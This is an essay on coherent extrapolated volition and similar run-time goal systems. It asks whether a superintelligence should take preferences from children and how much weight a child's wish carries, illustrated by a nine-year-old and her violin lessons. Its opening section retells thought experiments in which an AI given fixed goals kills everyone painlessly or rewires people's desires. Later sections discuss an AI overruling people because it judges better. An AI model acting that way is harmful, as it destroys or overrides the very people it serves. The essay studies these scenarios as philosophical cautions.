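# Children's developing preferences in an AI that takes its goals from people

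## What does it mean for an AI to take its goals from people, and where do children fit?

A run-time goal system is an AI design that works out its goal from people's preferences while it operates. Its designers write a procedure for finding out what people want, or would want after more thought, rather than setting the goal beforehand, and the system acts on the result. Much of the writing about such designs concerns superintelligence, an AI far better than the cleverest human at achieving its goals. The people it would consult are usually "humanity" or "society" at large.

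Children are a hard case for an AI that takes its goals from people, because their preferences are still forming. Adults make most decisions for them, sometimes against what the children say they want. An AI that helps raise a child may also shape the preferences it later takes its goals from, once the child has grown up. Anyone who builds such an AI has to decide what goals, if any, it should take from children.

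### Why not just write the goal in?

The case for having an AI take its goals from people starts with how badly fixed goals seem to go. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which you can't take back and which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. The genie can reshape almost anything, so it achieves its goals in ways nobody expected, and it applies its principles literally, without the common sense a human listener would add. If you give it the principle that pleasure is good, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running the same blissful experience in a loop.

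Muehlhauser and Helm expect much the same from a superintelligence whose goal is a moral theory. One that aimed to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one that aimed to satisfy human desires might find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. They argue that adding rules wouldn't solve the problem, because rules conflict and leave gaps, and a system with other goals would treat a rule as another obstacle.

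Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already given a different reason: any list will be too short. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Suppose programmers write down ten commandments and the AI, improbably, picks up the ten drives behind them more or less correctly. It would give no weight to anything else people care about, and it might keep everyone safe at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky also thought the programmers should not be the ones to decide, because they are ordinary people who do not deserve a bigger vote than anyone else.

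People's values also change over time. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia page that Yudkowsky edited, uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have had to live with that. Present-day programmers may be no wiser than the Greeks were, so writing in their values could cause the same problem.

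All of these are thought experiments, and Muehlhauser and Helm admit they cannot show that every moral theory would turn out badly. The literal-minded genie is also less convincing than it was in 2012. Developers now train AI models on huge amounts of human writing, and Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, according to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. But the worry about time remains, because an AI could understand a list of values perfectly and still be unable to revise it. Anthropic writes that by good values it does not mean "a fixed set" of correct ones, and it expects some of its own document to look misguided later. This reluctance to write down a final answer resembles the run-time approach, but Claude is not a run-time goal system in the full sense, since Anthropic trains the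 values in and keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known run-time goal system is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on the extrapolated wishes that humanity shares. Extrapolating someone's wishes means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought more and understood themselves better.

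Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it's in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A because he asked for it doesn't help him.

CEV extends this idea from one man and one fact to all people and all facts. It is based on what people would wish under four conditions. The first is that they "knew more", as in the diamond case. The second is that they "thought faster". For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a much simpler way after another week of thinking, and prefer it.

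The third condition, if we "were more the people we wished we were", deals with desires that people would disown. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but he really hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

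The fourth condition is that people "had grown up farther together". People form their views in company, so the AI should model them living and arguing with one another, not who each would become alone. Muehlhauser and Helm single out this condition as especially open to objection. It may matter most for a child, because so much depends on whom the child grows up with.

People's extrapolated wishes may not all match, and "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the parts that do, as Yudkowsky explains in a remark recorded in LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference in a tenth of humanity could offset a weak and muddled one in sixty per cent. In the 2004 essay, the AI also needs much more agreement to steer people into one particular future than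 to keep them out of one. Where the AI cannot predict what someone would come to want, Yudkowsky says the extrapolation has "spread", and he would have the AI leave options open and wait for people to decide. A child's extrapolation presumably has a great deal of spread.

In the essay's introduction, Yudkowsky says the text became outdated in two days but "isn't too far from the mark". He thought he had confused CEV as a starting procedure, which would ask humanity what it would like to run next, with CEV as a permanent arrangement for people to live under. He decided that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs belonged to the permanent arrangement and might make the starting procedure too hard to replace.

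The core of the idea survived the complaint. The Arbital page, which people were still adding to in 2023, bases CEV on what "currently existing humans" would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. These conditions don't include growing up together. The page also warns that CEV is far too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence.

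### Reading people once, or reading them as they go

A run-time goal system can read people's preferences at one moment or keep reading them. Yudkowsky's CEV begins from a single moment, with the programmers starting from "humanity's billions as they exist today" and the AI extrapolating from there. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) discusses CEV alongside a family of designs that AI ethicists call bottom-up. A bottom-up AI learns its ethics by interacting with people over time, much as children do, so what it has learned can change when the people around it change.

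Growing up causes different problems in the two designs. If the AI takes one snapshot, a child who is nine that day stays nine in the data, and the AI has to model all of the child's growing up. A forty-year-old already has a character, to which the model adds knowledge and reflection, but for a nine-year-old it also has to supply much of the character, and there may be several it could reasonably supply. The date of the snapshot also matters, which is uncomfortable. If the programmers had waited ten years, the same person would have entered the data as an adult, with an adult's opinions about how children should live.

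An AI that keeps checking a child's preferences has to guess less about how they will develop, because it can ask at nine, again at fifteen and again at thirty. But it has to act in the meantime, since many decisions about a child can't wait that long. By the later checks, the AI has also been part of the upbringing, so the preferences it finds are partly a result of its own influence. Arbital makes a similar point about whole societies: we can't simply ask a superintelligence to predict what people will think in a thousand years and then act on that, because what the AI does will affect what they think.

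CEV is only partly a snapshot. The system Yudkowsky describes would leave options open where it cannot predict, and would gradually give way to direct voting once people are "grown enough" that their decisions match their volitions. This metaphor compares humanity as a whole to a child who will one day manage its own affairs. The essay contains much less about actual children, apart from a passage on infants and a suggestion that a six-year-old might have to grow to eighteen before choosing where to go next.

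### Three decisions the designers cannot hand over

Anyone who builds a system like this has to choose what goes into it. Baum divides this choice into three decisions, which he illustrates largely with self-driving cars.

A person has standing if the AI uses their wishes or values to work out its goal. If a car learns how fast to drive from its passengers alone, only the passengers have standing. If they like to go fast, everyone else has to put up with the extra pollution.

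Measurement is how the AI finds out what a given source wants. If an environmentalist drives fast, an AI that records her driving will conclude that she favours speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will conclude that she favours saving energy. Either conclusion could be called her true view. CEV would measure an idealised version of her, but someone would have to choose the idealising process, including how long it runs and whether she reflects alone or in a group. Baum doubts that idealising always helps. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children, which would end humanity.

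Aggregation is how the AI combines the results, including how much weight it gives each source. For example, three people might rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so there is no winner until someone picks a further rule. The AI could consider how strongly each person feels, but then it needs a way to compare strength of feeling between people.

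Baum argues that the designers can't leave all this to the superintelligence, even if it is good at hard questions. If the AI is to ask people who should have standing, it must already have a set of people to ask, a way to read their answers and a way to add them up. He compares this to voting on who gets to vote. In the United States and other countries, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

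Yudkowsky saw this difficulty and hoped to reduce it. He thought the starting procedure only has to be good enough, because people's extrapolated wishes could then rewrite it. He allowed that different starting points might all lead to the same outcome, or might lead to different ones. So he and Baum agree that somebody has to make a first choice, but how far that choice binds later ones is unknown. Nobody has run such a process, so there is no evidence either way. It seems unwise to count on a bad start correcting itself, especially for people whom the start leaves out. Those people could include children, whom Baum lists among the hard cases of standing.

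### Ana and the violin

For a single child, an AI could consult three obvious things. The present wish is what the child wants now, judging by the child's words and behaviour. The parents' wish is what the parents want for the child. Projected adult values are the values the child will hold once grown up, as far as anyone can predict them, and they may depend on the child's upbringing.

Yudkowsky thinks the first of these normally takes priority with an adult friend. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and other people should not claim to know his volition better than he does. But he notes that society recognises "dangerous exceptions" to this rule, and the one he names is parents and children.

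For example, a nine-year-old named Ana wants to give up intensive violin training, but her parents want her to continue. Whether she continues or stops, she will probably grow up to be glad she did. An AI that takes its goals from people is helping the family, and it has to support one choice or the other.

Ana wants to stop playing the violin, and her parents want her to continue. In Baum's terms, an AI could treat the parents' wish in two ways. It could take the wish as evidence of what Ana would want if she could see further ahead. Baum calls this measurement by proxy, where someone who is available describes the views of someone who isn't. Or it could count the wish as the parents' own preference, because they have standing too and would love to have a violinist in the family. The parents might say the same thing to the AI in either case.

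Her projected adult values don't break the tie. Fred's case was easy because he would regret box A and be happy with box B. Ana would probably be happy with either future, though she would be a different woman in each. Even if the AI told her everything about both, she would still have to choose. Picturing her as having "grown up farther together" with other people doesn't help until someone says which people, and that depends a lot on the violin. The AI could wait and ask her when she is grown, but she will spend the years in between either practising or not practising, and those years will help shape the woman who answers.

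## Should children count as sources of preferences at all?

The AI in Ana's family can weigh her wish to give up the violin only if children count as sources of preferences. Under CEV they do, because the system extrapolates the wishes of every human alive when it starts, including newborns. Elections usually exclude people under about eighteen, and an AI's designers could copy that rule and consult only adults.

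On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends including very young children, even though they can't yet vote for or against anything. He gives four brief reasons. Ignoring the wishes of powerless people who are alive seems unfair, more so than ignoring the wishes of the dead. Young children will live in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out. And "everyone alive" is a simple boundary, so people who disagree about almost everything else might still agree on it.

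The point about fairness seems right, but it doesn't show that children should have standing, meaning that the AI should take part of its goal from them and not only look after them. A hospital can treat newborn babies fairly without asking them how to run the ward. The case for standing also requires the premise that people without it tend to do badly when their interests clash with those of people who have it. That premise is plausible, and most of the argument about children depends on it.

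If children should count because they will live in the future the AI shapes, then so should a child born a year after the AI starts. That child will live in that future for longer than almost anyone the AI consults, but CEV leaves the child out.

Relatives are an unreliable protection for children. An orphan may have nobody to take offence. Some parents would be more offended if the AI counted their fourteen-year-old's opinion of the family religion against theirs than if it ignored that opinion. Designers could also placate parents by giving the parents' own preferences extra weight, without listening to the child.

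"Everyone over eighteen" is also a simple boundary, and voters already know it. A commenter on the Arbital page lists other alternatives. A rich person might want weight to follow current influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these stands out enough to end the argument, and adds that if the aim is to prevent a fight, the natural policy is to give each person just enough influence to keep them from defecting. That policy would give a toddler no influence, because she can't defect.

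### Would adults' wishes look after children anyway?

CEV gives no standing to animals, and one argument for leaving them out could also apply to children. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that if people ought to care about other mammals, they would come to see this with more knowledge and thought, and their extrapolated wishes would protect mammals even if mammals had no standing. If people wouldn't come to see it, giving mammals standing might lock in a mistake. He adds that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange.

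The argument about mammals applies equally to children. Adults would care about children on reflection, so following adults' wishes could be enough to protect them. Yudkowsky concedes that the argument would also justify consulting only the people who built the AI, which he doesn't want. He therefore relies more on another reply, that mammals aren't sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead or getting angry about being left out. People who care about mammals can also use some of their own share of influence to protect them. But babies don't sponsor anything either, and a five-year-old's anger doesn't threaten anyone's plans, so by that test young children would be excluded along with mammals.

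Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* gives an answer that does block the step. He imagines a version of CEV that extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and another that extrapolates only men. On reflection, the executive or the men might turn out to care about everyone else as much as themselves. But there is a real chance they wouldn't, and everyone else would then count only as far as the executive or the men cared about them. Moret uses these cases to argue that animals should have standing. An adults-only CEV has the same fault, because children would count only as far as adults cared about them.

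The version with only men is the closer parallel. Men loved their mothers, wives and daughters, yet many legal systems gave women few rights for centuries. So adults' love for children doesn't guarantee that an AI following adults' wishes would treat children fairly. The danger is probably smaller for children than for animals, though. Moret points out that people care most about those who are close and similar to them, and he takes factory farming as a sign of how little they care about animals. Most adults care far more about children than about pigs, and all of them were children once.

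The worry about strange wishes does apply to babies. Yudkowsky suggests in his 2004 essay that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an ordinary human adult, and that this direction comes only from the baby's genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated from the baby's mind alone and acted on the result might turn the baby into a kind of super-infant instead of helping it grow up. This is one of his reasons for combining everyone's wishes rather than granting each person their own, since other people's wishes can then guide the baby toward ordinary adulthood. He is unsure even about this, and allows that people might later condemn him for endangering infants' free will.

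Counting a baby as a source of preferences would therefore make very little difference at first. Doing so by mistake may not do much harm, because in Yudkowsky's sketch muddled or unpredictable wishes have less influence. Wrongly leaving babies out seems worse, because although the first extrapolation could rewrite the rules about who counts, only adults would take part in that decision.

Including children at the start, however, does not guarantee that they will stay included. Yudkowsky admits that a selfish majority might vote to cut out everyone else. On Arbital he considers a check against such outcomes: a yes-or-no vote on the result, based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project and weighted by how much they contributed. Children would have a say in what the AI proposes, but since few of them would have contributed, hardly any would have a vote on whether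 it goes ahead.

### If parents count, does leaving children out do much harm?

About a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, which Baum considers a lot of people to exclude. He thinks excluding them is arguably unfair in itself and could also skew the AI's values. For example, young people tend to be more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people. This may not matter for a self-driving car, but it could matter for a chatbot or for a security robot that enforces proper behaviour in public. Baum cites the Pew Research Center, whose polls usually interview adults, so this is better evidence about twenty-year-olds than about ten-year-olds. Young children might skew the result some other way, or just repeat what they hear at home.

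Baum then suggests that leaving children out may not have huge consequences as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success, both privately and through governments and community groups. This seems right for many questions. Parents and children both need clean air, safe roads and good hospitals, so an AI that consulted only the parents would still learn of these needs.

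Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy is gay and his parents believe that this is wrong. They are saving for his university fees and vote for school funding, so they are investing in his success as Baum describes. They would also like the AI to steer him towards girls. If only the parents have standing, the AI won't weigh his wishes against theirs. So parents can be poor substitutes for their children on the same subject that Baum uses to show how excluding children could skew an AI's values.

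Other disagreements set parents and children against each other as groups, such as whether a parent may read a teenager's messages, hit a child, or take a child out of school to work. When parents misjudge hobbies or careers, their mistakes might roughly cancel out, with one family pushing the violin and another pushing football. Mistakes about how much power parents should have would mostly be in the same direction, so consulting more parents wouldn't correct them. Even parents who judge very well for their own child have a stake in how much power parents get. Baum's reassurance is more convincing about how much a society spends on its children than about how it lets them live.

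### Votes for children

Democracies face a similar problem, and some philosophers want to give children votes. Barta (2024) argues in *A Case for Thinking of the Children* that children should get a share of political representation because they are people with political interests, and representation should be proportional among such people. If people live to about seventy-two and childhood ends at eighteen, that share is about a quarter.

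Children could cast these votes themselves, with no minimum age. Parents could cast them for their children, an arrangement often called Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny. Or specially trained delegates could cast them.

The usual objection is that children aren't competent to vote. Barta replies that some older children are, and that incompetence alone isn't enough to exclude the rest. Their votes would have to be bad enough to work against children's own interests on average, and even then somebody else could vote on their behalf, since children who can't vote still have an interest in how that vote is cast.

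Barta argues for proxies with the example of a desert island, where Adam and Eve live with their young son Seth and a stranger named Narcissus, who cares only about himself. If only the three adults vote, Adam and Eve have to use their own votes to protect Seth. If each gives up a quarter of a vote for him, they keep three quarters each, Seth has half a vote, and Narcissus still has a whole one, so he gains by caring about nobody else. If Eve casts a fourth vote on Seth's behalf, she and Adam can keep their own. Yudkowsky's reply about mammals, that people who care can spend some of their own influence, would put parents in the position of Adam and Eve without the fourth vote.

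Barta also argues that the proxy system can't leave Seth worse off than he might have been without it, because the worst Eve can do is use his vote for herself, which leaves him with no vote, as before. But a second vote could help Eve harm him. Suppose she wants something that would hurt Seth, and Adam and Narcissus both oppose it. With one vote each, she loses two to one, but with Seth's vote she ties. Barta accepts that some guardians would misuse the vote, and answers that guardians only have to serve children better, on average, than other voters do. That may well be true, but it doesn't help the children whose guardians serve them worse.

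Opponents can also say that democracies don't really exclude children, because everyone gets to vote eventually. A ten-year-old can't vote now, but she will be able to at forty, like everybody else. Barta answers that some children die before they can vote, and that children's interests differ from adults', so a vote at forty doesn't make up for having none at ten.

### What changes when there is no ballot

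Some of these arguments carry over to an AI better than others. Barta's premises need little change. Political philosophers have considered giving people a say in a decision if it affects them or if they are subject to it, and *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) mentions both principles as guides to who has standing. Children would meet both tests if a powerful AI ran much of the world they live in.

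The competence objection is much weaker. Coherent extrapolated volition requires nothing of a child, whereas voting requires her to understand the candidates and choose between them. Yudkowsky imagines a detailed model of each person's mind, which the AI could use to estimate what the person would think after a year of reflection or fifty years of growing up. Adults can't work that out for themselves either, so it would be odd to exclude a nine-year-old because she can't. Yudkowsky also dislikes giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". It is still difficult to model how a child would grow up.

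Extrapolation also helps answer an objection Barta considers, that children would vote for endless ice cream parties and bankrupt everyone. He expects the opposite tendency to matter more, since children will live longer and so have more reason to care about the distant future. Real eight-year-olds may not act on that reason, but an extrapolated eight-year-old, who knows how long she is likely to live and what bankruptcy is, presumably would.

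An AI also has less need of proxies. In an election, someone has to vote on a baby's behalf, but an AI can use what parents know about their child as evidence and still give the weight to the child's own preferences. It can also notice that the gay teenager and his parents disagree, which his parents' ballots wouldn't show. The AI is then rather like one of Barta's trained delegates, and his worry that delegates might serve themselves without oversight still applies. Checking an AI's prediction of what a six-year-old would want after decades of thought would be much harder than comparing a delegate's vote with what a child says.

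The argument that children can wait because everyone eventually gets a turn depends on there being another election. If an AI takes a single snapshot of adults' wishes and acts on it for good, a child who is nine that day never gets a turn. This may be the best reason for a snapshot design to give children standing from the start. An AI that keeps consulting people could add the child at eighteen, but by then it would have acted for nine years on other people's wishes about the world she grows up in.

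Giving children standing leaves open how much their wishes count. In Yudkowsky's sketch, strong preferences count for more, and so do preferences backed by a settled philosophy. Ana may have strong feelings about the violin, but few nine-year-olds have a settled philosophy. Designers could therefore give every child standing and end up with an AI that mostly follows adults.

### Children born after the start

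Baum thinks future generations, whom CEV leaves out, are at greater risk than living children, because people tend to value the future less than the present. A baby born next year will at least have parents among the people consulted, but someone born in three hundred years won't. Future people could also vastly outnumber those alive today.

The obvious repair is to add people as they are born, but doing this carelessly could go badly wrong. Moret considers an AI that tries to satisfy everyone it expects to exist after it acts. It could create huge numbers of digital minds whose wishes are easy to grant, and these wishes would outweigh everyone else's. He proposes that the AI act on the extrapolated wishes of whoever exists at the time, then add any newcomers and recalculate. The extrapolated wishes of those already included would then determine which new minds the AI creates, and would reflect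 the fact that each newcomer will have a say.

Moret's rule stops the AI from packing the electorate, but people could still try. Baum lists births among the ways people could manipulate an AI that follows society's values. He notes that Israel has long had a fertility policy aimed partly at keeping a Jewish majority, and that many countries have used forced sterilisation to limit the size of certain groups. A government that expected a powerful AI to count each person's preferences would have a new reason to adopt such policies.

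Barta considers the same worry about elections and finds it implausible that parents would have children to gain votes, since another child costs a great deal and another vote is worth very little. A couple should have even less reason to do so to influence an AI that consults eight billion people. This argument is less reassuring about governments and religious movements, which can encourage millions of births while parents bear most of the cost. Suppose there are two communities of ten million adults each, and couples average three children in one and one and a half in the other. If everyone counts equally from birth, the faster-growing community's share of the total rises from half to about 59 per cent.

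Denying children standing would remove this incentive only if the AI consults people just once. If it keeps consulting them, the larger community will still gain influence when its children grow up. It would help more to keep parents from controlling their children's share of influence. Under Demeny voting, parents gain influence as soon as a child is born. If the AI extrapolates the child's own wishes instead, a community gains only if its children would still share its values after learning more and thinking longer, and it can't be sure they would. Designers could also give every family the same total influence, but then a child with five siblings would count for less than an only child.

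## How much authority does a child's present wish have?

Giving Ana standing doesn't settle what the AI should do when she says she wants to stop playing the violin. It might act on her wish as evidence about what is good for her, since only she knows how the lessons feel to her. Or it might act on her wish because the decision is hers to make. In that case the wish has authority, and other people should respect it even if it is a poor one.

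An adult's wish is usually good evidence of what is good for them, and it also has authority over what others may do. It has authority without being good evidence only when the adult seems to be making a mistake. Suppose Ana's uncle, who is forty, decides to sell his violin, and all his friends expect him to regret it. His wish is weak evidence about what is good for him, but it still has full authority, so his friends may argue with him but may not hide the violin.

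Brighouse, in *How Should Children Be Heard?*, draws a similar distinction between authoritative and consultative views. A shopkeeper can't ask a customer to reconsider buying a bottle of water, because the customer's view is authoritative. A philosophy teacher may ask students what they would like to read and then assign something else, because their views on how to learn philosophy are consultative. Brighouse thinks that children's views are consultative even where an adult's would be authoritative. Adults should often give a child what she wants, but only because it will serve her interests, and the adults have to judge what those interests are. An AI built on this principle would often let Ana stop. If it predicted that she was wrong about her interests, it could overrule her, whereas an AI that gave her wish authority would still let her stop.

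### At three, nine and fifteen

A three-year-old's wishes are good evidence of how she feels now, but much worse evidence of how she will feel that afternoon. If Ana at three screams when someone puts her coat on, something about the coat bothers her. But Brighouse points out that children may not realise that skipping lunch will make them bad-tempered later, or that rough play with the dog will set off their asthma. Even very young children can think ahead a little, though. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, cites an experiment in which the psychologists Atance and Meltzoff described situations to children and asked what they would need to take. About 74 per cent of three-year-olds chose correctly, as did 91 per cent of four-year-olds and 97 per cent of five-year-olds. The needs were physical, so the result is only weak evidence about children's ability to make longer-term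 plans, such as planning a career.

At nine, Ana knows a lot about violin lessons, but she doesn't know what it is like to be a professional musician or an adult who wishes she had kept playing. Her parents can't tell her what either would be like for her. Adults have the same trouble with some of their biggest decisions. Godwin cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that nobody knows what being a parent is like before becoming one, and that having a child often changes what a person values. By fifteen, Ana's wishes are probably about as informative as an adult's on most everyday matters. She may judge some of these, such as which friends treat her well, better than her parents do.

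Authority doesn't grow in quite the same way. Hardly anyone thinks a three-year-old should decide her own bedtime. Parents do let small children decide some things, but only within limits, as an example in Schapiro's *Childhood and Personhood* shows. A father asks his two-year-old daughter which pyjamas she wants. If she picks thin ones on a cold night and he can't talk her out of it, he will insist on another pair, which he couldn't do to his wife. His daughter gets to decide only as long as he accepts her choice.

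Many people would say that by fifteen, some decisions, such as whether to believe in God, belong to the child. LaFollette argues in *Circumscribed Autonomy* that an older child shouldn't decide alone who looks after her, but that her preference should have substantial weight. People probably disagree most about children around Ana's age, who have definite opinions and can explain them, but whom adults still overrule every day.

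### Mill's exception

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's freedom in order to protect other people, but not for the adult's own good. He made an exception for children, who he said "must be protected against their own actions".

Mill argues in part that adults are usually the best judges of their own interests, so people who interfere for an adult's own good will often get it wrong. Children are not the best judges of their interests, so this argument doesn't apply to them. But it doesn't apply to an adult who judges as badly as a child either, and Godwin notes that Mill protects that adult from interference anyway. Mill must therefore think that adults' wishes have some authority that doesn't depend on good judgement, and he needs to explain why children's wishes lack it.

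Mill's example of an unsafe bridge covers some of the cases. A man is about to cross the bridge without knowing the danger, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The man is much like Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the wrong box. When a toddler reaches for a pan of boiling water, pulling her away is no more of an insult than pulling the man back from the bridge. Ana's case is different, because she knows what stopping the violin means and wants to do it.

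### Are a child's choices its own?

Mill doesn't explain what about children could justify treating their choices as not quite theirs to make. Tamar Schapiro (1999) offers an explanation in *What is a child?*, and *Childhood and Personhood* restates it step by step.

She starts from a strict reading of Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never treat one another merely as means. On this reading, forcing or deceiving an adult is wrong even when it does the adult good, because it takes away the chance to say yes or no. So choosing badly is never enough to justify overruling someone. If it were, people could justifiably force literacy lessons on adults who can't read.

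Schapiro allows for an exception. Suppose a friend who normally enjoys her job becomes severely depressed and sets out to resign. Schapiro thinks you might be entitled to distract her, even by a trick, if the depression has taken over her decision-making. In that case, stopping the resignation doesn't override her own decision, because she hasn't really made one.

To apply this to children, Schapiro compares actions to property. You can cause an action without being its author, just as you can hold an object without owning it. Authors have a settled point of view from which they accept or reject their impulses, and they are responsible for the result. Children are still forming that point of view, and instinct partly governs them until they finish. A child therefore resembles the depressed friend who is no longer herself, except that the child has yet to become herself. On this view, adults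 who overrule a child don't wrong her as they would wrong another adult.

Adults have to earn this authority, because being ruled by adults is no better in itself than being ruled by instinct. They must look after the child's interests, help her learn to govern herself, and give reasons that she could one day accept as her own principles. Schapiro adds that only full persons can do this, since a child learns to act freely from people who already do. If Schapiro is right, an AI that isn't a person in her sense could advise Ana's parents but couldn't take over their authority.

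In 1999 Schapiro thought that children gain authority one area at a time, so a nine-year-old might already have authority over her hobbies but not her choice of school. She changed her mind in a later paper, where she argues that adults are in charge generally because children aren't yet authors of their actions, and that adults decide which freedoms to grant by asking how well the child would use them. An AI following the earlier view might have to let Ana decide whether to stop playing the violin, while one following the later view would mostly ask whether stopping is a good idea.

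The weakest step in Schapiro's argument is the claim about what children are like. Amy Mullin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* summarises, thinks autonomy requires much less than Schapiro supposes. In her view, people act autonomously when they govern themselves in the service of what they care about, which can be a person, an activity or a principle. They need some control over their impulses, some lasting concerns, an understanding of how their actions serve their goals, and some confidence that those actions will work. They don't need to examine their values critically or be independent of other people.

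Many nine-year-olds meet that standard in parts of their lives. If Ana has wanted to play football for a year, gets up early for matches and understands that violin practice takes time away from it, her wish to stop violin is her own in Mullin's sense. If she wants to stop because Tuesday's lesson went badly, the wish may not be her own. Mullin still allows adults to overrule children who are badly informed, very impulsive or at risk of serious harm. But whereas Schapiro puts adults in charge until the child grows up, Mullin thinks they need a reason that applies to this child and this decision.

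### Two patients with the same infection

Godwin argues that children's limited abilities do not give adults a general licence to overrule them. The argument concerns children old enough to say what they want and believe. Coercion is unpleasant and humiliating, so it can be justified for someone's own good only if the benefit outweighs this harm. A person's abilities matter because they can make coercion pointless.

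Godwin imagines an official who wants to save three townspeople from diabetes. One refuses to believe that sugar has anything to do with it. Another believes it but can't resist sweets. The third understands the evidence and will change diet without help, so coercing that person would do harm and no good. Adults are more often like the third person than children are, so there are fewer occasions for overruling adults. But this doesn't explain what to do when an adult and a child have the same difficulty.

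Godwin then describes two hospital patients, aged twelve and forty-two, with identical foot infections. Each has a 50 per cent chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99 per cent chance if a surgeon amputates the foot. Both understand the numbers, what death means and how people live with a prosthetic foot, and both prefer antibiotics alone. The doctor tells the older patient that this is a poor choice but an adult's to make, and tells the younger one that nobody has to follow a child's poor choice. If the twelve-year-old asks why, the doctor can't say that adults choose better, because this adult has made the same choice.

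Schapiro could answer that only the older patient is the author of the choice. Godwin replies that no plausible test of authorship separates adults from children. A demanding test excludes most adults too. In a twenty-year study of moral reasoning by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and colleagues, fewer than one in ten participants ever reasoned from principles of rights or a social contract, and none reached the most Kantian stage. An easy test, such as having some order among one's impulses, includes nearly every child who can talk. Schapiro confirmed to Godwin that she had designed her picture of childhood to fit the way adults treat children. Her picture describes what children would have to be like for that treatment to be justified, but leaves open whether Ana is like that.

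People often defend age limits as a practical necessity, because nobody can test everyone. This defence would be weaker for an AI that had known Ana for years and could estimate her abilities far better than anyone could from her age alone. But the AI would also discover which adults can't manage their diets or their drinking, and Godwin expects most people to object if better tests led to more control over adults.

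Godwin also asks whether a group that reasoned better than the average adult would be entitled to run ordinary adults' lives. Superintelligence makes this a practical question. If its designers let it overrule Ana simply because it judges better than she does, they give it the same reason to overrule her parents. They could avoid this by giving adults' wishes authority however badly adults choose, but then, like Mill, they need some other reason to deny Ana's wishes the same authority.

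Godwin's argument doesn't show that a nine-year-old should have the final say. The twelve-year-old in the example is unusually well informed, and Godwin accepts some paternalism towards people of any age when the stakes are high and the imposition is small. But the argument does make it hard to treat overruling a child as harmless. Ana will feel humiliated or frustrated if the AI ignores her, whether or not her wish has authority, and the AI should weigh that against the expected benefit of overruling her.

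### What would a right to choose protect?

Philosophers disagree about what rights are for, and their answers affect whether a baby has any. On the choice theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. If you owe me money, I can insist on payment or let you off. A baby can do neither, so on this theory she has no rights. On the interest theory, someone has a right when one of her interests is important enough to put other people under a duty. A baby's interest in food clearly qualifies.

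Brennan (2002), in *Children's Choices or Children's Interests*, argues that a child's rights at first protect her interests and, as she becomes able to choose for herself, come to protect her choices, including ones that aren't good for her. On this view, nobody has to pick one theory for a whole life. This fits how most people treat a baby and a seventeen-year-old, but it leaves open how quickly the change happens, and so how to treat a nine-year-old, who is somewhere in the middle.

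Brighouse uses the interest theory throughout. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he separates welfare rights, such as rights to food and schooling, from agency rights, which are rights to act on one's own judgement. Children have welfare rights and a right to help in developing the abilities they will need to make their own decisions, but they don't yet have the right to be the final judge of what to do. Brighouse argues that giving them that right too early would endanger both their present welfare and their chance of becoming independent adults. A parent may even use diversionary tactics to get a child away from a harmful friend, though it would be insulting to treat a husband or wife that way.

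An obvious objection is that some fourteen-year-olds have better political judgement than some adults. Brighouse replies that there has to be a rule and that these teenagers only need to wait, which opponents of votes for children also argue. In his view, incompetent adults keep their rights partly because it is hard to set up an arrangement that would look after their interests better than they do. A capable and well-meaning AI might do this, so this part of his defence of adults' rights looks fragile.

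Brighouse has another, stronger argument. People's lives usually go better when they identify with what they are doing, and they tend to identify with things they had a say in choosing. He applies this to adults and to many children nearing maturity, but it's not obvious why it shouldn't apply to younger children too. A nine-year-old who chose football herself will probably enjoy it more than one whose parents signed her up, even if the AI could have predicted that football would suit her. So the fact that Ana chose something can be a reason to support it, even on a theory in which only her interests matter.

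### Is a child better off getting what she wants?

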